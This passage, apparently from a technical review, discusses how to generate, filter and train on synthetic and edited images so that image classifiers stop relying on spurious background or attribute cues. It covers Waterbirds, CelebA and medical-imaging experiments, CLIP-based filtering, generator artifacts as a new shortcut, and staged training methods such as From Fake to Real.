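Progress on settings is less clear. Jiang and colleagues added a category of unusual scenes, on which Stable Diffusion XL scored 64.0 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 64.5. This was Stable Diffusion 3.5's weakest category, although their method raised its score to 74.5.

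Hu and colleagues tested more recent models on deliberately difficult prompts. One category of prompts contradicts common knowledge, such as a request for a football team celebrating finishing last. The table gives the percentage of images generated from these prompts that met every requirement.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana: 5.9% | Nano Banana Pro: 27.8% |
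| OpenAI | GPT-Image-1: 7.0% | GPT-Image-2.5: 23.0% |
| ByteDance | Seedream 4.5: 0.0% | Seedream 5.0 Pro: 24.1% |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.1 dev: 2.9% | FLUX.2 dev: 3.6% |

When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 reached 33.0%. Only closed models improved by a large amount. Users can steer these models through prompts but cannot modify their denoising, which Jiang and colleagues' method requires. FLUX, whose weights are public, improved very little.

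A duck in a forest is a much easier request than most of the benchmark prompts, so the low scores do not mean that current generators usually put the duck on a pond. The benchmarks don't measure how often that happens, but generating a few hundred test images would show it. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that following prompts more closely doesn't guarantee better training data.

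## Checking that edited images keep their labels, and discarding those that fail

Each edited image can be compared with its original, so one can check individual edits as well as the proportions of the whole set. A faithful edit makes the requested change, keeps the intended label and changes nothing else that matters. If someone edits a photograph of a gull over the sea to put the gull in a forest, the edit can fail because the background is not a forest, because the bird is no longer recognizable as a gull, or because something else that matters has changed.

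| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The requested change is missing | The gull is still over the sea | Share of edits in which a background classifier finds forest |
| The label is wrong | The gull has become a crow | Share of edits in which a bird classifier finds a waterbird |
| Something else has changed | The gull has a different pose | Pixel differences where the picture should stay the same, and changes in other labelled attributes |

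One edit can fail several checks at once, so the share of edits that pass every check is worth counting directly. If each of three checks passes 90% of the edits, anywhere from 70% to 90% could pass all three.

The pixel difference is easy to compute when the edit should affect only one region. With a mask M that is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere, it is

$$D = \frac{\sum_k (1-M_k)\,|x'_k - x_k|}{\sum_k (1-M_k)}$$

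where x is the original, x′ is the edited image and k runs over the pixels. This doesn't work for turning a woman into a man, which changes most of the face.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, propose three tests that need no mask and no knowledge of how the editor works. Let f(x, a, a*) be the edited version of image x, where a lists the image's attributes, such as bird type and background, and a* lists the attributes it should have afterwards. The tests are

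$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\; f(x, a, a)\big)$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(\hat a_k(f(x, a, a^*)),\; a^*_k\big)$$

$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\; f(f(x, a, a^*),\, a^*,\, a)\big)$$

Here d is a distance between two images, â_k is a classifier that predicts attribute k from an image, and d_k compares the prediction with the requested value. Composition measures how much the image changes when no change is requested. Reversibility measures how far the image is from the original after an edit and its reversal, much like CycleGAN's cycle loss.

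Effectiveness applies to every attribute in the list, including those that should stay the same, so it can detect a missing change, a wrong label and a change in any other labelled attribute. The two distances can also detect unlabelled changes, such as a different bill. In a causal model, true counterfactuals satisfy all three properties exactly.

Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on handwritten digits with random colors. The table shows results for changing the digit while keeping its color. Lower distances are better.

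| Editor | Composition | Correct digit after the edit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.0 | 10.5% | 0.0 |
| VAE that ignores the original image | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

An editor that returns every image unchanged gets perfect scores on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore warns that a model can be judged the best only if it beats the others on all three.

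Repeating a test can reveal damage that is missed after a single pass. After ten requests to change nothing, the distance between the ordinary VAE's output and the original had grown from 6.0 to 17.4. That is nearly the distance for the VAE that does not use the original, so the image had lost most of its identity.

Edits that make the requested change more reliably often preserve less of the rest of the image. Monteiro and colleagues edited faces from CelebA-HQ using a VAE with 42 sets of latent variables. Keeping all 42 from the original face gave a composition distance of 3.7 and an F1 score of 0.85 for producing the requested smile or its absence. Keeping only eight raised F1 to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9.

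In the digit experiments, a VAE trained on biased data also learned to change the color along with the digit. When each digit had its own narrow range of colors in training, the VAE still produced the right digit 97% of the time, but its average color error rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the color range. Resampling the data to break the link between digit and color reduced the error only to 6.4%, because some combinations were missing altogether. When 1% of the training digits had random colors, resampling reduced the error to 2.3%.

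Composition and reversibility are awkward tests for diffusion editors. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition as ill-defined for models that use a guidance scale, presumably because guidance exaggerates the requested attributes even when the image already has them. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), however, defines all three tests. Reversibility has the same weakness as CycleGAN's cycle loss, because an editor that hides information about the original waves in the new trees scores better than a faithful one, which has to invent new waves when reversing the edit.

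### Why realism scores do not measure faithfulness

FID compares sets of images, not each edited image with its original. If an editor replaced every photo of a gull over the sea with a real photo of another waterbird in a forest, the FID against real waterbirds on land would be close to zero, even though no image had been edited. An editor that changed nothing would also produce realistic images.

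Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured realism and effectiveness separately. One test was to add or remove a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) without changing the patient's sex or other attributes. They used classifiers to evaluate the results. KID is a metric related to FID, and lower scores are again better.

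| Editor | Effusion as requested | Sex preserved | KID (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 1.61 |
| Flow model on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 1.24 |
| RadCF, their own method | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.83 |

The diffusion model's images were far more realistic than the VAE's, but about two-thirds of them did not show the requested change. The VAE nearly always made the change, but it often altered the patient's apparent sex too. KID alone would not have revealed either problem.

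### Ranking images with CLIP

Filters apply such checks to individual images and discard the failures. Basu and colleagues filter whole generated images, but the same score would work for edits. It combines two similarities:

$$\text{score}(x') = \alpha\,\text{sim}(z', t_c) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(z', \bar z_g)$$

Here z′ is the image's CLIP vector, t_c is the vector for the text "Photo of a [class]", and z̄_g is the average vector of the real images in the group. With α = 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. Basu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring 75% of images in each group.

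They compared this with random selection and with each half of the score alone, using clustered DreamBooth images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% |
| Class name only | 87.0% | 83.8% | 72.7% |
| Group center only | 84.7% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Both | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

The combined score beats random selection by about three points on every dataset, but another of their experiments casts doubt on the Waterbirds gain. Keeping all the images gave 88.1%, the same as filtering with the combined score, and keeping the best half gave 86.4%. The number of images hardly mattered on this dataset, so discarding a random quarter should do little harm, and the 84.9% from random selection may be partly bad luck. On the more biased version of Waterbirds, the filter did better than keeping everything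 (84.2% against 81.8%), which makes sense if models borrowed from the opposite group produce more bad images.

The text half of the score uses a prompt that names the class but not the background. An image of a waterbird on a pond matches "Photo of a waterbird", so only the group center, an average of 56 photographs, can lower its score for showing a pond. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) instead ranks each image by its match with two prompts, one for the class and one for the domain, and averages the two ranks. Discarding the worst-ranked 10%, 25% or 50% of images did not consistently improve results.

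Selecting images with high similarity scores also favors typical ones. Selecting by the group center alone did worse than random selection on UTKFace, where variety among the faces mattered a lot. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that generators already produce too many typical images of each class. Filtering by CLIP similarity to the label did so poorly that they left it out of their main plot.

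Their alternative finds each real image's nearest neighbor within its class. Images that are the nearest neighbor of some other image form a typical set, and the rest form a varied set. The method then selects synthetic images that are close to real images in either set but lie in a direction away from the typical ones. It consistently beat the other selection methods on standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But those benchmarks test whole classes, and a rare group with 56 photographs offers far fewer real images to compare against.

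### Images that CLIP passes from outside the dataset

The clearest failure of the CLIP score comes from the UTKFace version with a bias ratio of 0.999. Basu and colleagues had too few real photographs of female children to compute a reliable group center, so they set α to 1 and used only the class name, which for this group is "female". The score therefore had no term for the child's age or for how much the picture resembled the dataset.

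CLIP gave no grounds for rejecting the pictures of girls that were greyscale or quite unlike UTKFace photographs, because they showed what the text described. Images of boys could get through too, because a rule that always keeps the best 75% must keep some bad images whenever more than a quarter are bad.

One possible remedy is to compute the center from all the training faces. This center couldn't confirm that an image shows a girl, but it might identify pictures in a style unlike the training images, and computing it requires no real images of the rare group. Keeping images above a fixed minimum score would also be safer than keeping a fixed share of them, provided that someone sets the minimum by looking at images near the cutoff.

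### Filters that use the original classifier

Dunlap and colleagues use two filters in ALIA, their method for changing the setting of a photograph. The first removes edits that have failed completely. It uses CLIP to compare each image with "a photo of a bird" and with vaguer descriptions such as "a photo of an object" and "a photo of geometric shapes", and removes the image if a vaguer description fits better.

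The second uses a classifier trained on the original data. For each class y, the threshold t_y is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label on training images of that class. If ŷ is the most likely class for an edited image x′, the filter removes the image when

$$p_{\hat y}(x') \ge t_{\hat y}$$

Filtering keeps only the images on which the classifier is less certain. A confident correct prediction suggests that the edit changed too little to be useful, and a confident wrong one suggests that it turned the object into another class.

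With both filters, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9% on the wildlife-camera images, from 71.3% to 72.7% on bird species, and from 70.2% to 71.4% on Waterbirds. Only the gain on bird species is large compared with the variation between runs. Neither filter directly checks whether anything else in the picture changed.

*Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) reuses ALIA's first filter but replaces the second. It uses CLIP to compare each image with the names of all the classes and discards images that match their own class poorly. Unlike ALIA, it does not discard images that a classifier already recognizes with confidence.

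DDB, which repaints the object and keeps the background, also relies on an ordinary classifier trained on the biased data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues keep an edit only if it passes two tests. Take a photograph of a landbird whose bird the editor has repainted as a waterbird. In the first test, the classifier's landbird probability for the edited image has to be below its average on real landbirds:

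$$p_{\text{landbird}}(x') < \Psi_{\text{landbird}}$$

If the probability is still as high as that, the edit probably left the old bird in place.

The second test checks whether the repainted region is responsible for the new prediction. It uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a classifier's score among the pixels. For pixel k, the attribution is

$$IG_k = (x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{waterbird}}\big(x + s(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x'_k}\,ds$$

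where f is the classifier's waterbird score and s moves gradually from the original image to the edited one. Adding up the attributions inside the mask gives

$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\, IG_k$$

and the edit passes if ρ is above a chosen threshold. If nothing outside the mask has changed, ρ equals the whole rise in the waterbird score. The two tests then overlap but are not the same. An edit that smears the bird away could lower the landbird score without raising the waterbird score, so it would pass the first test and fail the second.

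| Dataset | Edits discarded | Worst-group accuracy without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 924 of 2,412 (38%) | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 8,308 of 14,000 (59%) | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MetaShift | 433 of 800 (54%) | 80.6% | 81.2% |

The CelebA gain is the largest, but it is only about seven test images if blond men are the worst group. On MetaShift, discarding more than half of the edits made almost no difference. The Waterbirds gain is also less certain than it looks, because accuracy with the tests was below the 91.3% reached without them when Yazdan Parast and colleagues learned the word for each class from 10, 20 or 40 example images instead of 30. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter at least as much as the filter.

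### When the filter shares the bias

A classifier trained on biased data is an unreliable judge of waterbirds on land, the images that the training set most needs.

The Waterbirds experiment with ALIA is an extreme case because the classifier behind the filter was trained without images from either minority group. The table shows what the filter would do with some edited photographs of waterbirds, using invented probabilities and a 95% threshold for both classes.

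| Edited image, labelled "waterbird" | Classifier's prediction | Filter's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gull in a forest | Landbird, 97% | Discard | Keep |
| A gull still over the sea | Waterbird, 98% | Discard | Discard |
| A gull that has become a crow, in a forest | Landbird, 99% | Discard | Discard |
| A gull on a beach | Waterbird, 60% | Keep | Keep |

The filter does not separate good edits from ruined ones, because the forest alone is enough to produce a confident prediction of "landbird". Edits with ambiguous settings are more likely to pass. The gain of about one point on Waterbirds does not measure how many good forest images the filter removed.

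DDB has the same weakness, which is easier to see because the background does not change. The method starts from the images that are easiest for the classifier, so most of their landbird probabilities are already above average. If the classifier used only the background, repainting the bird would not change those probabilities, and the first test would discard nearly every successful edit. Since 62% of the Waterbirds edits passed both tests, the classifier must respond to the bird to some extent. But the edits that pass probably show large, conspicuous birds. A small heron half hidden by bamboo is more likely to fail, although it would be a more useful training image.

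Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data harms such a classifier. They trained classifiers to identify the digit and its color from images in which color depended on the digit, apart from 1% with random colors. On test images without this link, digit accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Resampling the biased data to make color and digit independent raised accuracy to 96.7%. The less accurate classifiers still ranked image editors in nearly the same order. This supports using them to compare editors, but a filter has to check individual images, and its errors will tend to fall on the unusual combinations.

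Resampling needs at least a few real images of every combination. Where there are none, one can cover the spurious attribute before classifying the image. DDB already has a mask around the bird, so one could use it to replace the background with plain grey. The grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that even an ordinarily trained network would then classify the bird well. A second model can check the background separately, as long as someone first tests both models on real images of unusual combinations.

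### Checking 100 images by hand

People can tell whether a gull is in a forest without training images of the rare group, so a hand audit is a useful check on any automatic filter. The auditor draws 100 images at random from those that passed the filter and checks, for each one, whether the requested change happened, whether the label is still correct, and whether anything else that matters changed.

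For the second question, the auditor should see the edited image without the original or its label, because either would reveal the answer. For the third, the auditor should see the two images side by side. Having two people judge the same images also helps, especially when the label depends on distinguishing species that a layperson could confuse.

If a share p̂ of n sampled images fails, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is approximately

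$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This is the Wilson interval, which also works with few or no failures. For a sample of 100, it gives the following ranges.

| Failures found | Likely range of the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 4% |
| 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 10 | 6% to 17% |
| 20 | 13% to 29% |
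| 50 | 40% to 60% |

A sample of 100 images is enough to tell a good set from a bad one, but not to measure a low failure rate precisely. Five failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of 10%. At that rate, bad pairs could already account for nearly a third of a consistency penalty, as in the example of the blond woman whose hair an edit had darkened. Anyone planning to use such a penalty would therefore want a larger sample.

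Each group should also have its own sample, because a pooled failure rate can look acceptable even when most of the failures are in the rarest group. If 100 images are split equally across four groups, each group has only 25, and two failures in a group leave a range of 2% to 25% for its failure rate.

A second sample, drawn from the discarded images, can be used to estimate how many usable ones the filter removed. Suppose 30 of 100 discarded Waterbirds edits from DDB were usable. Then between about 200 and 370 of all 924 discarded edits would be usable. If those were mostly small birds in thick forest, the filter would be removing hard examples along with the failures, and the auditor could put the usable ones back.

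## Training so that generator artifacts do not become a new cue

Balancing a training set with synthetic images can mislead a classifier that recognizes generator artifacts, the traces that distinguish synthetic images from real ones. This can happen even if every synthetic image shows the intended bird on the intended background. The table splits the Waterbirds training set by background and source (real or synthetic) after synthetic images bring every group to 3,498 images.

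| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 3,498 | 56 | 98% |
| Land, synthetic | 0 | 3,442 | 0% |
| Water, real | 184 | 1,057 | 15% |
| Water, synthetic | 3,314 | 2,441 | 58% |

Each background now has equal numbers of both birds, so background alone no longer predicts the label, but background combined with source (real or synthetic) does. A classifier could apply the old rule to real images (land means landbird, water means waterbird) and the opposite rule to the 9,197 synthetic ones. It would be right on 11,311 of the 13,992 training images, or 81%, without using any features of the birds. The synthetic images would not improve its test accuracy, because the test images are all real and it would apply the old rule to all of them, getting both minority groups entirely wrong.

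How much this cue can raise training accuracy depends on which images one adds. The last two columns give the best training accuracy a classifier could reach from background alone and from background and source together.

| Way of adding images | Synthetic images | Background alone | Background and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | – |
| Fill every group to 3,498 | 9,197 | 50% | 81% |
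| Balance each class separately | 4,315 | 77% | 97% |
| Add a balanced set | 9,197 | 65% | 65% |

Balancing each class separately needs the fewest images but creates the strongest new cue. Every synthetic image then belongs to a minority group, so the combined rule fails only on the 240 real minority images. (The 77% is just the share of landbirds.) With a balanced set, knowing an image's source does not improve on the background rule.

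### Why adding images cannot break the link

Qraitem and colleagues prove that some such correlation always remains. Let Y be the label, B the spurious attribute and G the source, real or synthetic. Suppose one class appears more often with one value of B and another class more often with the other, as landbirds do with land and waterbirds with water. Then, for every possible set of added synthetic images,

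$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

Synthetic images cannot make the label independent of the combination of background and source, because adding them doesn't change the real rows of the table. Landbirds make up 98% of the real images on land and 15% of the real images on water. Independence would require both figures to equal the overall share of landbirds.

The argument holds under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. In CelebA, women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people, so the theorem as stated does not apply. But 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the real images are blond, and adding synthetic images cannot change those percentages either.

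The theorem does not quantify how useful the correlation is. Adding a balanced set of 100,000 images to Waterbirds would leave the real images as biased as before, but the background rule would be right on only 52% of the combined set, so a classifier would gain little by learning it.

### When the classifier can tell the sources apart

The correlation also does no harm if the classifier cannot tell real images from generated ones. The background is then the only shortcut left, and it no longer predicts the label after filling the groups.

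Research on detecting generated images suggests that they are often easy to distinguish from real ones. *FerretNet* (2025) traces artifacts to two steps of generation. The compressed code that the generator produces may differ from the codes of real images, and the decoder adds further flaws. In *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers isolated the second step by using Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to compress and rebuild real photographs. They trained one detector to distinguish photographs from these rebuilt copies and another to distinguish them from copies made with a GAN. The first did better on images from diffusion models and the second on images from GANs. So the autoencoder leaves recognizable traces even when it is only rebuilding a real photograph, and those traces differ from a GAN's.

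Even with a perfect generator, real and synthetic images can differ in size, format or compression, and a model can learn those differences as a cue. *Stay-Positive* (2025) describes a detector that had learned to associate WEBP compression artifacts with real images, because some of the real training images were WEBP files. Anyone mixing sources should therefore save all the images at the same size, in the same format and with the same compression, which takes little effort.

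These detectors learned to find artifacts because they were trained to. Finding artifacts would also help a bird classifier a great deal on the filled Waterbirds set, even though that isn't its task. It is less clear whether the classifier learns to find them before it learns to recognize birds.

### Dropping real images or passing them all through the generator

The theorem assumes that every real image stays in the training set unchanged. One way around it is to delete real images until each group has 56, then add a balanced synthetic set. This makes the label independent of background and source, but discards 95% of the real images. Training only on balanced synthetic images discards all of them.

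Another way is to give the real images the same traces as the synthetic ones. *DinoLizer* (2025) describes detector training in which researchers pass natural images through an autoencoder, so that the detector cannot rely on differences in content. For a bird classifier, one could pass all the real photographs through the autoencoder that produced the synthetic ones. Both sets would then carry the same decoding traces, though probably not the same denoising traces. Adding a little noise to each photograph and having the diffusion model remove it would imitate those too, but it might alter details such as the bill. The test photographs should go through the same process, or they will differ from everything in training.

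An autoencoder that fits the data better leaves fewer artifacts. Xing and colleagues moved a chest X-ray editor from one hospital dataset to another and ran it with no change requested. With the old autoencoder, the output differed visibly from the input around the lungs. Adapting the autoencoder to the new dataset cut the perceptual distance between input and output from 0.092 to 0.015. Retraining the entire flow model that generates the autoencoder's codes, without adapting the autoencoder itself, did not help.

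### Pretraining on synthetic images, then fine-tuning on real ones

Qraitem and colleagues keep all the real images and separate the sources in time. Their method, From Fake to Real (FFR), has two stages:

1. Train the classifier on a synthetic set with equally many images in every group.
2. Continue training it on the real images, with ERM or a robust method such as Group DRO.

Each stage uses images from only one source, so the source cannot help predict the label. The first stage gives the network features that work for every group, and the second adapts those features to real photographs.

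In the second stage, the network can relearn the background rule from the real images, which are still biased. FFR limits this mainly by changing the network slowly. Qraitem and colleagues list learning rates as low as 10⁻⁹. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at that setting 20 epochs would hardly change the weights. On some datasets they also froze the batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals by their average and spread. They chose these settings separately for each dataset and bias ratio, using validation sets that could have as few as ten images of a group.

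The table shows their results on SpuCo Animals, averaged over bias ratios from 0.95 to 0.999.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 ± 5.4% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2 ± 0.3% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, balanced set added | 48.9 ± 5.8% | 76.8% |
| Mixed, gaps filled | 59.5 ± 8.2% | 75.6% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6 ± 5.4% | 82.8% |
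| Synthetic, then real (FFR) | 72.6 ± 2.3% | 83.4% |

FFR beat the better way of mixing real and synthetic images by 13 points on the worst group. Training on the real images and a balanced synthetic set together did no better on that group than training on the synthetic images alone. Reversing FFR's two stages also lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points, although the average hardly changed. Qraitem and colleagues think the classifier trained in reverse order overfitted to the synthetic images.

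FFR also did better on faces. With a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, it reached 82.8% on CelebA-HQ, compared with 64.9% for the better mixing method.

A robust training method can partly offset the harm of mixing real and synthetic images if it treats source (real or synthetic) as part of the group. Averaged over the three datasets, such a method raised worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0% when a balanced synthetic set was added to the real data. FFR with plain ERM reached 70.3%, and using Group DRO or resampling in its second stage added about three points. Qraitem and colleagues argue that counting source doubles the number of groups and makes the optimization harder. On Waterbirds, the 56 real photographs of waterbirds on land would again form their own group, and the network could memorize them just as it does without synthetic images.

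### Did the mixed classifiers really use artifacts?

Qraitem and colleagues give evidence that classifiers trained on a mix of real and synthetic images learned to use generator artifacts. They plotted each network's internal vectors on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together. Real and synthetic images formed two separate clusters after mixed training but lay closer together after FFR. They also made heat maps of the image regions that affected the predictions. In synthetic pictures of dogs, the mixed classifiers relied on errors such as a paw with three toes, while the FFR classifier relied on the rest of the dog.

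On synthetic test images, the classifier trained on gap-filled data had a worst-group accuracy of 68.7%, 14 points below its average across groups. The difference was seven points for FFR. This is what one would expect if the classifier trained on gap-filled data had learned a reversed background rule for synthetic images.

This evidence is not conclusive, because a network can represent the source without using it to choose a label, and a few heat maps may not be typical. The classifier trained with an added balanced set also had a ten-point difference on synthetic images, although background and label were unrelated in the synthetic images it had seen. If it had treated real and synthetic images separately, nothing in its training would have led it to use the background on synthetic ones. It seems to have applied the rule it learned from the real photographs.

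Another of their experiments is relevant, although they ran it for a different purpose. They pixelated, blurred and added noise to the synthetic UTKFace images, which must have made them far easier to tell from real ones. If artifacts were the main problem with mixing, these changes should have hurt mixing much more than FFR.

| Method | Original synthetic images | Corrupted synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
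| Mixed, gaps filled | 36.5 ± 12.8% | 29.5 ± 6.7% |
| Mixed, balanced set added | 40.2 ± 10.3% | 32.9 ± 6.1% |
| FFR | 56.2 ± 3.7% | 50.6 ± 4.0% |

The losses were about seven points with mixing and six with FFR, a difference well within the uncertainty. The source may already have been so easy to recognize that corruption added little. But part of FFR's advantage may also have a simpler explanation than artifacts, such as a better starting point for training on real images.

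### A second test on Waterbirds and CelebA

Basu and colleagues found the same advantage for separate stages with images from their clustered DreamBooth models. Training in two stages instead of mixing in a balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 48.3% to 84.1% on CelebA. On UTKFace the difference was only about one percentage point.

On CelebA, the classifier had already reached 83.9% before it saw any real photographs. Training on real and synthetic faces together lowered this by 36 points, almost to the 47.8% of ordinary training. A classifier would behave this way if it had learned one rule for synthetic faces and kept the old one for real faces. The drop may also have occurred because blond men were still rare in the mixture, since the selected synthetic set was less than a tenth the size of the real one. But this doesn't explain why the result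 was still only 46.7% when synthetic faces were added to make all groups equal in size.

### Refitting the last layer or the whole network

Basu and colleagues differ from FFR in the second stage, where they refit only the final layer, using real images sampled equally from each class. The model therefore learns its features only from balanced data, and the biased real images can change only how the classifier weights those features. This also removes most of the need to tune the learning rate.

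They reran FFR, which fine-tunes the whole network, on the most biased version of CelebA, with a bias ratio of 0.999. Its worst-group accuracy was 22.8%, below the 31.7% of ordinary training on real images. Refitting only the last layer, with images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, gave 77.1%. The two methods also used different prompts and losses, so the gap may not come only from which layers were trained. Qraitem and colleagues had found FFR stable up to the same bias ratio on their own tasks, where they tuned it for each setting.

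Group DRO did not fully protect the network either. Basu and colleagues pretrained on clustered DreamBooth images and then applied Group DRO to the whole network at the same bias ratio. Group DRO reached 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Refitting the last layer reached 84.2% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA.

Training the whole network is much safer when the second stage uses balanced data. Basu and colleagues also tried a subset of the real data in which every group was cut to the size of the smallest one. This subset has 224 images for Waterbirds, 5,548 for CelebA and 412 for UTKFace. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original datasets.

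| Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, all real images | 87.8 ± 0.5% | 85.0 ± 0.4% | 76.0 ± 1.2% |
| Last layer, balanced subset | 87.4 ± 0.3% | 83.9 ± 1.4% | 70.2 ± 1.5% |
| Whole network, balanced subset | 87.7 ± 0.3% | 88.8 ± 1.3% | 74.6 ± 2.6% |

On CelebA, fine-tuning the whole model on the balanced subset scored almost four points higher than the best last-layer result. The other two subsets are probably too small for full fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, it made little difference whether the whole model or only the last layer was tuned.

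### Real images first

The reversed order did poorly on SpuCo Animals, but *AIM-Fair* shows that it can work. It trains a classifier first on biased real faces and then on balanced synthetic ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, with the spurious attribute in parentheses. The first two tasks use CelebA and the third uses UTKFace.

| Training | Smiling (gender) | Smiling (age) | Gender (ethnicity) |
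|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 71.5% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Synthetic only | 78.5% | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| Mixed, balanced set added | 73.7% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Mixed, gaps filled | 75.1% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Real, then synthetic: last layer | 77.4% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Real, then synthetic: whole network | 82.7% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Real, then synthetic: selected weights | 84.2% | 87.8% | 84.3% |

Mixing again did worse than synthetic images alone on all three tasks, but this time training the whole network in the second stage beat refitting only the last layer. The two findings are consistent if performance depends on how much the network can change while it trains on biased data. In this order, the biased data came first and shaped all the features, so the whole network had to be trainable in the balanced stage to correct them.

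The quality of the synthetic images probably explains why this order failed on SpuCo Animals, since a classifier trained last on synthetic images picks up their faults. On SpuCo Animals, synthetic images alone gave 51.2% and the reversed order gave 59.6%. On the smile task, with gender as the spurious attribute, the same two setups gave 78.5% and 82.7%. Those faces were generated from 50 detailed prompts with varied head poses. With a single plain prompt, synthetic images alone gave only 43.3%.

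The last row of the table comes from choosing which weights to update. The gap between biased real data and balanced synthetic data has two parts, a change of source and a change of bias. To separate them, *AIM-Fair* adds a third dataset, synthetic images with a bias like that of the real ones. For weight group j, with average gradients g on the real data (R), the biased synthetic data (S₁) and the balanced synthetic data (S₂), it computes

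$$\Delta_{1,j} = |g_{R,j} - g_{S_1,j}|, \qquad \Delta_{2,j} = |g_{S_1,j} - g_{S_2,j}|$$

The first difference reflects the source, and the second reflects the bias. Training then updates only the weights that rank low on the first difference and high on the second. This scored between one and two points higher than updating all the weights. The best setting kept 88% of the weight groups from each ranking, so the method froze only a small part of the network.

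### A test with very few real images

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, compared training on a mix of synthetic and real images with training on them in separate stages, using nearly identical data. The task was to recognize COVID-19 in chest CT slices. They generated 40,000 slices, divided equally by sex, age group and diagnosis. One classifier trained on these together with 500 real slices. The other trained on the synthetic slices first and then on 585 real ones at a tenth of the learning rate.

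The classifiers' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. Averaged over ten subgroups of sex and age, mixing scored 0.70 and separate stages scored 0.81. In the worst subgroup, mixing scored 0.16 and separate stages scored 0.52. The worst-subgroup scores may depend on very few people, because the dataset has about 98 slices per patient and the smallest test subgroups can have fewer than 200 slices.

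Artifacts are unlikely to explain this difference. The synthetic set was balanced, and real slices made up only about 1% of the mixture, so learning a special rule for them would have barely helped the classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the synthetic slices outnumbered the real ones by 80 to 1 and so left them little influence on training. In a separate stage, only the real slices determined the final adjustments.

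Their results with more real data support this. Mixing the same synthetic slices with all 58,499 real ones raised the average score from 0.78 without synthetic data to 0.85, and the worst subgroup's score from 0.17 to 0.33. That was still below the worst-subgroup score of the classifier fine-tuned on 585 slices.

### Mixing that works

*DDB*, which repaints the bird and keeps the background, is the clearest example that mixing real and edited images can work. Before filtering, about 96% of its edited images on land were waterbirds and about 99% of those on water were landbirds, so a classifier could predict the label almost perfectly from the background and whether the image was edited. Yet a classifier trained on the edited and real images together reached about 91% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over the settings with a learned word. Evidently, a classifier does not have to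 use the image source even when it correlates strongly with the label. The real and edited images share their backgrounds and camera quality, so the remaining traces of editing may be harder to pick up than the bird itself.

One can also penalize the classifier for relying on generated pixels. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, start with images from ALIA, which changes the setting around an object. They compare each edit with its original and treat the pixels that changed most as the edited region. With a mask M that is 1 on the unchanged pixels and 0 on the edited ones, they add the penalty

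$$L_{\text{PG}} = \big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where f_y(x) is the classifier's score for the correct label. The gradient measures how much the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Keeping it low in the edited region discourages the classifier from using either the new background or the artifacts in it.

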